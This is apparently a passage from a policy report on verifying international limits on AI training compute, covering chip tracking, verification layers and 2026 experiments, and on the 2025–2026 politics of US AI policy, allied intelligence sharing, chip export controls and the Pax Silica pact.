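The tests that AI institutes run check only whether declared work follows the rules. If all four claims are true, no large breach has happened. But a state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the checks, and it will choose the weakest. If a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build the hidden data centre. The verifier's chance of catching the state would then be about 30 per cent, however good the other checks are.

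### Counting chips and following them

The simplest way to check a declaration of chips is to send inspectors to each declared data centre. They would count the chips and install tamper-evident cameras. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin these inspections at once if the host let the inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and AI inspectors could do the same.

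Counting chips works better if inspectors also know how many there should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only a few companies can make them: TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML alone builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to the data centre and then to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites chemical weapons inspection as a precedent, since it controls ingredients as well as finished weapons. It also compares cloud companies to banks, which report on their customers, but notes that a developer with its own data centre has no such intermediary to report on it.

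A state could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Using several servers narrows the area. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart expect that new chips would need better protection against tampering.

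States could try out verification on export controls first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines location checks with audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies sell to each customer. It also suggests comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, which exporters already do to some extent. It argues for starting with export controls because the checks would help enforce existing rules even if states never reached a wider agreement on AI.

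### Six layers

A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to find out what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods that could show this, which they call layers. If fully developed, each layer could check all four claims by itself. A verifier would use several because they fail for different reasons, so one layer may catch a trick that defeats another.

| Layer | What it can catch that others may miss | State of the method in 2026 |
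|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The exact code and data a chip used, even in small jobs | On sale in basic form, but probably too weak against a hostile state |
| Network taps | A job unlike the declared one, even if the chips' own records are false | First pilot under way |
| Analog sensors | Work missing from every digital record, because it still draws power | Experiments on single chips |
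| Whistleblower programmes | A plan to cheat, before any chip is running | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | A breach that no employee chooses to report | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | A breach in a state that refuses to cooperate | Agencies exist, but outsiders can rarely check their evidence |

Verification inside the chip needs two features that some AI chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep signed records of what the chip ran. Confidential computing lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. Both sides first read and approve a program. The developer then supplies its encrypted model, and the verifier supplies its encrypted test questions. The chip runs the program on both and releases only a signed result, which may be as little as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute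 has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

This layer gives the most detailed view, but it relies on the inspected party's own chips to report accurately. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken security features from leading chip companies, and makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, adds that confidential computing requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and does not yet suit the largest models.

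Engineers could go further and build chips that block forbidden work. These chips would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and whoever controlled them could shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

**Beside the chip.** The next two layers use separate devices that both sides can examine and engineers can add to chips already in use. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines, and analysts compare it with the traffic the declared job should produce. The most complete taps would require a redesign, because they would have to sit inside equipment that manufacturers now package with the chip. One proposal puts a secured processor and the AI chip in a case that shows or resists tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two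 years and fit it to existing chips.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to use taps when neither side trusts the other's processors. The host records the traffic and commits to the records before anyone chooses which ones to check. It can do this with a hash, a short code computed from the data that will no longer match if anyone alters the data later. The verifier then picks records at random and examines them on computers with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has a similar aim for all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but does not address undeclared chips.

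Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as current or temperature. They provide less detail than taps, which may be an advantage because they reveal less about the developer's methods. Baker and colleagues pair these sensors with a direct check in which some of the declared work is repeated.

A developer could give the verifier a saved copy of its model from every hour of a training run. The verifier picks an hour at random, loads the copy from the start of that hour onto a small cluster that both sides have secured, and repeats the training with the declared code and data. If the result closely matches the next saved copy, that hour was probably genuine. If a share *f* of the hours is false and the verifier checks *n* hours chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false hour is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of the hours are false, 60 checks give about a 95 per cent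 chance of picking one, whether the run lasted a month or a year.

In practice the match is never perfect, because chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier has to tolerate small differences without accepting a forgery, and researchers have not fully solved that problem. Re-running shows only that the declared work was real. To check whether the chips did anything else, the verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the site's total, as estimated from sensor readings, and judges whether the remainder is big enough for a breach.

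Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and any of them might notice a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. A whistleblower programme would let employees see part of what their employer had declared and meet the verifier regularly in private, perhaps with a reward for true reports. In interviews, verifiers would ask many employees agreed questions and look for inconsistent answers. Neither method needs new technology, and both could expose attempts to cheat the technical layers of verification, since someone has to carry them out. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and teams may shrink as AI does more of the engineering.

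National intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. But secrecy and the third-party rule may keep the other members of an agreement from seeing the evidence.

### What researchers tried in 2026

When the three reports came out, hardly anyone had tested the technical layers against an adversary. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that a verifier could recognise training from its power consumption if a state tried to disguise it. Experiments in 2026 gave more encouraging results, though on a very small scale.

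Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured the current flowing into a chip and used labelled examples to build a program that distinguishes training from other work. The program was 97 per cent accurate, even for families of models that it had not seen. Some disguises cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

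Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. His program learned only what the chip's current looked like during permitted activity, either idling or inference (using a finished model to answer requests), and flagged anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 with a probe on its power supply, then tried five ways of disguising training. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

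This is a good result for a cheap sensor outside the chip. But the model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording caused nearly constant alarms, so the verifier would at least know that something was wrong, but a corrupted one could make the program miss training without warning.

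False alarms would also add up. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor, and each sensor raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a verifier would still have to combine readings from many chips before sending an inspector.

Two companies are building larger trials. Amodo, an engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is fitting network taps to a rack of H200s to try out re-running, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other trial, in which two servers with 16 H100s will be attacked at a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the system, and the institute decides how to attack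 it without showing Lucid the plan first. They will publish the results even if the system fails. The project has 18 months to test whether outsiders can confirm where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded.

Both accounts come from companies that want to develop this technology, but Lucid acknowledges that its system is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't detect chips outside the system. Lucid also cites a review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms had advanced well but that most of the work to turn them into secure, installed systems was behind schedule.

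Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify agreements to pool resources in a shared project, since each member can see what the project does. They saw little prospect of verifying rules on AI in weapons, even after five years. The work of 2026 fits that timetable only if the serious effort has begun, and so far the work consists mostly of small teams and pilots.

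### How long a hidden tenth would take

The time a breach takes depends on how many chips a cheat can use. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second, which is roughly an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of their top speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

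An agreement might prohibit training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit the site's 100,000 chips would reach in about 29 days. If the owner declared 90,000 of the chips and hid the other 10,000 elsewhere, the hidden chips alone would need about 289 days.

The limit an agreement sets on training compute matters as much as the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements that would ban training above a limit, which ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

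| Limit on one training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years |

A good count of chips therefore gives the other methods more time to find a secret training run. The count doesn't have to be perfect, but the more chips it misses, the faster those methods must work. Suppose that inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies together have a one in five chance each month of discovering a secret run. They would catch it about 19 per cent of the time within 29 days and 88 per cent of the time within 289 days, if each month's chance is independent of the others. A site that is well hidden in the first month may be just as well hidden in the ninth, so the true figure for 289 days is probably lower.

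A data centre with ten thousand chips is also close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a state that tried to hide a site could make it harder to find.

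The worldwide count also has gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Nobody has shown that those chips are in one place or that anyone is hiding them. But a million chips working together would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, so an agreement would need a better count before it could rely on slower detection methods.

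Errors at declared sites matter in the same way. Lucid aims to estimate a chip's computing work from its power use to within 10 per cent. If the estimates for a site with 100,000 chips were 10 per cent too low overall, the uncounted work would equal that of 10,000 chips, as much as the hidden tenth. A shortfall that large would require a consistent error, because random errors would largely cancel out across so many chips.

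The margins also shrink over time, because developers find more efficient ways to train and need less compute to reach the same capability. If a dangerous capability came to need a tenth of the compute, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP to keep covering it, and the hidden tenth would again need only 29 days to reach the limit. Developers can also spread training over several sites, each too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the newest capabilities while societies prepare defences, since it probably can't hold back any fixed capability for good.

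### When the parties are allies

Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that the host government, its companies and its chip suppliers may all be colluding to deceive the verifier. Allies can usually assume less collusion. If Britain wanted to know whether an American company had trained a model above an agreed size, its main worry would be that the company had misled both governments. Washington could then help by giving British inspectors a legal right of entry, comparing their findings with its own records and prosecuting the company for any false declaration.

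Allies can also trust the hardware more easily. Confidential computing requires trusting the chip's maker, and Britain or Canada might trust an American company where China would hesitate. Between allies, the system would mostly have to withstand a dishonest company rather than a foreign state, so security that is too weak for a treaty between rivals might be enough.

The intelligence partnerships would make it easier to let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. Officers from one Five Eyes country already work inside another's agencies, so the governments know how to clear a foreigner to enter a sensitive building. A cleared British engineer could visit an American data centre that also did classified work, as long as the Americans kept the engineer away from the classified part. The allies could also pool their intelligence on undeclared sites in other countries.

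Intelligence is less useful when allies check one another. A British operation to learn what an American company was hiding could damage the relationship that supplies most of Britain's warnings. Allies would have to rely more on inspections, verification devices and staff willing to talk, all of which require the host's consent, and giving that consent is a political decision.

Inspections can put trade secrets at risk even between allies. The inspectors' own country may have a company that competes with the one they are visiting, and a model's weights are valuable to any thief. The host state's military or intelligence services may also rent the same chips, and a record of what the chips did could reveal what those services were working on. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. They also propose a special data centre whose hardware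 and code both sides have verified. Each side would send confidential material there, and only agreed answers would come out.

A more modest check might help allies most. It would prove that a company is running the same model that an institute tested. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought this was achievable with current methods and useful to companies, which want to know if an insider has altered a model. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype. With such proof, Japan's institute could rely on a British test without wondering whether the company had since changed the model.

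Private testing would also help with sharing tests whose questions are themselves dangerous, a problem the AI institutes have not yet solved. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, even when the questions are classified. An American laboratory could then test whether a French company's model would help with nuclear weapons, without either side revealing its secrets.

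### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a dispute about verification by testing the methods together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they signed another setting the same limit for explosions for peaceful purposes. More than a decade later, neither treaty had been ratified. American governments said that instruments far from the test site could not reliably show whether a Soviet explosion exceeded the limit.

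The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about 50 feet from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from one end, and how fast this happens shows the size of the explosion, as *Test ban compliance* explains. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements and objected that the Americans might use such close access to spy on its weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods.

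Each country then set off a bomb at its own test site while the other measured it. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was on 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said that Washington hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Both teams brought their own equipment to each site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitors (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

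On the day of the second explosion, Washington announced that the experiments had shown its method to be effective and unintrusive, according to another statement archived at the Reagan Library. Washington had wanted that conclusion from the start. But the experiment did help the two sides agree on procedures, and the 1974 treaty was ratified in 1990. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the procedures.

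There are two reasons to be careful about using the experiment as a precedent for AI. The methods came before ratification but 14 years after the first treaty was signed, so the two governments already knew which number they had to measure. Better instruments also can't settle a dispute if one side doesn't want an agreement. Critics argued that seismic methods had been adequate all along and that the dispute gave governments that wanted to keep testing a reason to delay.

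An AI version could be fairly simple. Two governments would agree on a training run and carry it out at a declared data centre in one country, where each side would estimate the run's size with its own sensors. They would then repeat this in the other country and compare both sides' estimates with the true figures. Allies could do this first, using a model that contained no secrets, to find out which instruments both sides would accept. It need not cost much by the standards of 1988, though it would be a large project for this field. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secured processors beside AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware.

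Such an experiment could show how well the sensors work at a site inspectors know about, but it would do little to help them find others. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. The search for undeclared chips would therefore still depend on counting chips, watching for large buildings and hearing from people with inside knowledge.

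## Changes in US policy, strained intelligence sharing and a pact on chips, 2025 to 2026

Letting an ally test a model or enter a data centre is a political decision, and US politics changed in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Over the next two years, the US government still sought allies, but mainly to buy American AI and help secure the supply of chips.

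### The Paris refusal and two new names

France and India hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, part of the series that began at Bletchley Park. About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two governments with the most experienced testers, refused. Their closest allies signed, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the rest of the G7.

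The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also warned other governments against taking AI infrastructure from authoritarian states. The British government, by contrast, said the statement gave too little practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. It denied that it was following the United States. The statement was not binding and dealt largely with access, work and energy, so staying out did not reduce either country's ability to test models.

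The American position became harder and more general. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the US delegation presented "the rejection of global governance" as a route to "real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sovereignty here meant other countries running their own AI systems, built with American technology. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a later text with a confusingly similar name, dates from 10 November 2026 and is much closer to what London had asked for. It covers frontier models, and its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

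Three days after the 2025 summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute was already testing models for several of these dangers, so the change mostly removed subjects from its remit.

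The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its new tasks were to assess adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden back doors, and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, finding them less capable than the leading American models and far easier to hijack.

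That last task makes CAISI an awkward partner for the EU's AI Office, whose job includes enforcing European law against American developers. Both belong to the Network, which dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. If the AI Office asks CAISI how a model behaved in a test, CAISI may then have to resist whatever the AI Office does with the answer. CAISI is a better fit with the UK's institute, since both now put national security first.

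### Four interruptions in intelligence sharing

The four known disruptions of 2025 matter here because a secret warning about a frontier model would travel through the same channels, although none of the disruptions concerned AI.

After a public quarrel between Trump and President Zelensky in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed the pause on 5 March. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that a US agency had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that supplies commercial satellite images. British newspapers reported that the United States had told Britain not to pass on American material either, an application of the third-party rule. On 11 March, after talks in Jeddah, the United States and Ukraine announced in a joint statement that the United States would lift the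 pause immediately. Ukraine then regained access to both the intelligence and the satellite images.

In July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, ordered American agencies not to share intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any foreign government. CBS News reported in August that the memorandum was dated 20 July and covered the Five Eyes. Analysts had to mark the material NOFORN (no foreign nationals). The order did not restrict what American diplomats could tell their counterparts, or the sharing of military intelligence unrelated to the talks, such as details that help Ukrainian forces. It is unclear whether or when Washington lifted the order.

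In October, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans and sometimes held things back. They had not formally suspended any sharing, but judged case by case, watching for political use of intelligence and for the risk that it would contribute to human rights abuses. They said that they still worked very well with the CIA and the NSA, and that they were sharing more with a group of other European services.

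In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about boats in the Caribbean suspected of carrying drugs. For years, British intelligence had helped the US Coast Guard stop such boats and arrest their crews. In September 2025, the US military began destroying the boats instead, killing the people on board. According to CNN, British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to take part in them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false. The British government would not discuss intelligence matters, and neither government announced that any sharing had stopped or resumed.

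The United States withheld intelligence from Ukraine and from its own closest allies, and two of those allies reportedly withheld intelligence from the United States. Each restriction was narrow, and the routine exchange of intercepted messages seems to have continued throughout. The Five Eyes survived worse quarrels in the last century, and these episodes do not show that it is ending.

The motive is less familiar. Traditional limits on sharing protect a source from exposure, a risk that careful rewriting can often remove. Dutch and British officials worried about what the recipient would do with accurate information, which rewriting cannot prevent. The old agreements tell a recipient to use intelligence only for the stated purpose, but they rely on the recipient to enforce that rule on itself. An ally that depended on Washington for warnings about AI would also have learned in March 2025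 that the supply could stop within days over an unrelated dispute, and that the cut might extend to commercial services bought through the US government.

### Why one country cannot control chips alone

Chip controls are the part of AI policy where Washington most needs its allies' laws as well as their goodwill. A modern chip factory needs hundreds of machines, and companies in three countries make most of them. Saif Khan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that American firms had a little over 40% of the world chipmaking equipment market by value, Japanese firms about 30%, and European firms, mainly ASML in the Netherlands, about 20%. Together they had more than 90%, while China had about 1%, though its share has grown since.

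Market shares are a limited guide to a government's leverage, because a factory needs a machine for every step. A government can stop production by itself if its companies are the only source of the machines for one step. If companies in two countries make competing machines for that step, both governments have to block sales.

| Step in making a chip | Main suppliers | Governments that must refuse |
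|---|---|---|
| Printing the finest patterns, with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML | Netherlands |
| Printing slightly coarser patterns, with deep ultraviolet light through water | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan |
| Coating the wafer with light-sensitive film and developing it | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Etching the pattern into the wafer | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US and Japan |
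| Inspecting the result | KLA, several Japanese firms | US and Japan |

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, which has probably held back Chinese chipmaking more than any American rule. A refusal by the United States alone is far less effective for etching machines, because Tokyo Electron can take the order and Chinese firms now make respectable machines of their own. American toolmakers lost orders to Europeans in much the same way under the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 1990s.

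A delay between allies' export controls can do as much harm as a gap in them. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan the following January. But Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect only in July 2023, and the Dutch controls in September. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. ASML attributed much of the rise to a backlog of older orders, and most of the machines were for less advanced chips, but Chinese buyers clearly had time to stock up before the controls took effect.

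Washington can act without its allies' consent through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad if they depend on American technology. Nearly all chipmaking machines do; ASML's light sources, for instance, come from a subsidiary in San Diego. When Washington extended the rule to more equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries. Using the rule against them would be quicker than persuading them, but it would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a strong reason to design out American parts and antagonise the governments whose customs officers have to enforce the controls.

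Two bills in Congress would tighten export controls, one by pressing allies and the other by limiting the White House. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the spring of 2026 to stop allies from selling equipment that American firms may not sell. It would give allied governments a fixed period to match American equipment controls, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it already reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It still needed the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president, whose own decision had prompted much of the bill's support. The MATCH Act also had to pass both chambers.

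That decision came in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was much better than anything China could make in quantity. The Dutch government, which had turned away Chinese orders at Washington's request, could fairly ask why it had done so. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* counted the sale as a bad sign for the State Department's new supply-chain pact with allies, because the department launched the pact in the same week.

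### Pax Silica, from seven signatories to two dozen

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that coordinates the security of AI supply chains, especially chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Accounts differ on which states founded it. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* both count the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended the launch, as founders. Singapore's digital ministry, whose own official signed, lists only seven signatories (MDDI, 2025). Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended as guests.

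| Date | New signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | 7 |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar | 8 |
| By early June 2026 | UAE, India, Finland, Sweden and others | 14 |
| 25–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama | 24 |

MeriTalk reported Qatar's signature, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists the ten that joined at the second summit in June. The total changed afterwards, or sources counted it differently. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) gives 25 signatories by August, while *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

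The early members cover much of what it takes to make a chip. Japan supplies machines and chemicals, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, Britain is home to the chip designer Arm, and American firms run large design centres in Israel. Australia mines lithium and rare earths. Qatar and the UAE offer cheap energy and very large investment funds. The countries that joined in June filled the most obvious gap, because the Netherlands brought ASML, and Germany makes the mirrors and lasers inside ASML's best machines. Chile and Argentina have lithium, Kazakhstan has uranium and other minerals, and Panama has the canal.

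Pax Silica clearly chose members for their materials, machinery and money, whereas intelligence alliances choose members that can keep secrets, and the AI institutes' Network chose bodies that could test models. Only three of the Five Eyes signed at the launch, and Bean notes that critics fault the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico. Canada has critical minerals, ample hydroelectric power and a long record of sharing secrets with Washington, so its absence is hard to explain on supply-chain grounds. Trade disputes between the two governments are a more likely reason.

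### What the declaration commits its members to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and noncommittal. Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "understand the importance of". They declare a shared interest in areas ranging from minerals refining and energy to data centres and "frontier foundation models". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to act against dumping and overcapacity, which is widely taken to mean China, though the text never names it. On export controls, they only recognise the importance of cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Each government therefore keeps its own rules and licences, as under Wassenaar, but without Wassenaar's common list.

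The declaration's most important promise to a country without frontier developers is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and it gave no ally a claim against the US order of June 2026 on models. MDDI described the whole declaration as non-binding when it announced Singapore's signature.

Observers disagree about the pact's purpose. Some have called it a club whose members could use chokepoints in the chip industry to put pressure on others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that this reading misses the emphasis of the text, which mentions semiconductors only once, and describes Pax Silica as partly a way to market the American technology stack. The June summit supports Carnegie's view. Alongside the main declaration, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity,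 and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A country could sign one without the other. Estonia, for example, signed the AI statement and became an observer of the initiative, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

Joining Pax Silica was delicate for the EU, which has the strictest AI law of any large market. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", shortly after the Commission had adopted measures to build up Europe's own chip industry. French critics thought joining would weaken that sovereignty, and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The quotation is from Euronews, as cited in Tao's *EU joining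 Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reason to publicise a quarrel among Western allies. The article also reports the Commission's confirmation that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, which answers part of the French objection but makes it harder to say what Europe gained.

### The San Francisco declaration of November 2026

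On 15 November 2026, eleven months after the launch, a smaller group of ten governments tried to make the commitments more specific by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat in San Francisco. The ten, which included all seven original signatories, were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Helberg told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by Open Magazine, that a joint text was needed because one country may know how to design a chip, another may build the machine that makes it, and a third may own the port that ships it.

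The new text defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that members want to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Critical infrastructure covers energy, transport, communications, logistics and digital platforms. These definitions are broad enough to include a chip design program, a power station and a container terminal. Some EU governments worried that such broad rules could limit their freedom to regulate technology.

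The ten governments also proposed five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology

Any coordination of export controls would presumably fall to the group on technology security. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, observes that the declaration sets up neither a common list of controlled technologies nor a binding system of limits on exports to China. CoCom had both a common list and a veto. A working group could still compare licence refusals before a rival supplier fills the refused order, the point at which allied controls have most often failed. China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that AI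 belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it.

Public records show little funding for the pact so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and hoped private investors and sovereign funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that reviewed the federal records, could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bean reports that critics have called the initiative unfocused and US-centric, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

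On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would begin in Panama. It would attach cryptographic records to shipments, use AI to compare manifests with customs declarations, and speed trusted cargo through while inspectors concentrated on the rest. Companies had eight days to apply. The department offered up to $50 million, although the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no record of a winner. If the system is built, Panama's customs officers will have a small, working version of what verification researchers recommend for following chips from the factory towards the data centre.

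## Claude Mythos and the US order that cut off foreign users, April to June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went beyond chip controls, which limit who can build a frontier model, and tried to control who could use one. Its order applied to British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. As a result, two new Anthropic models were offline for eighteen days.

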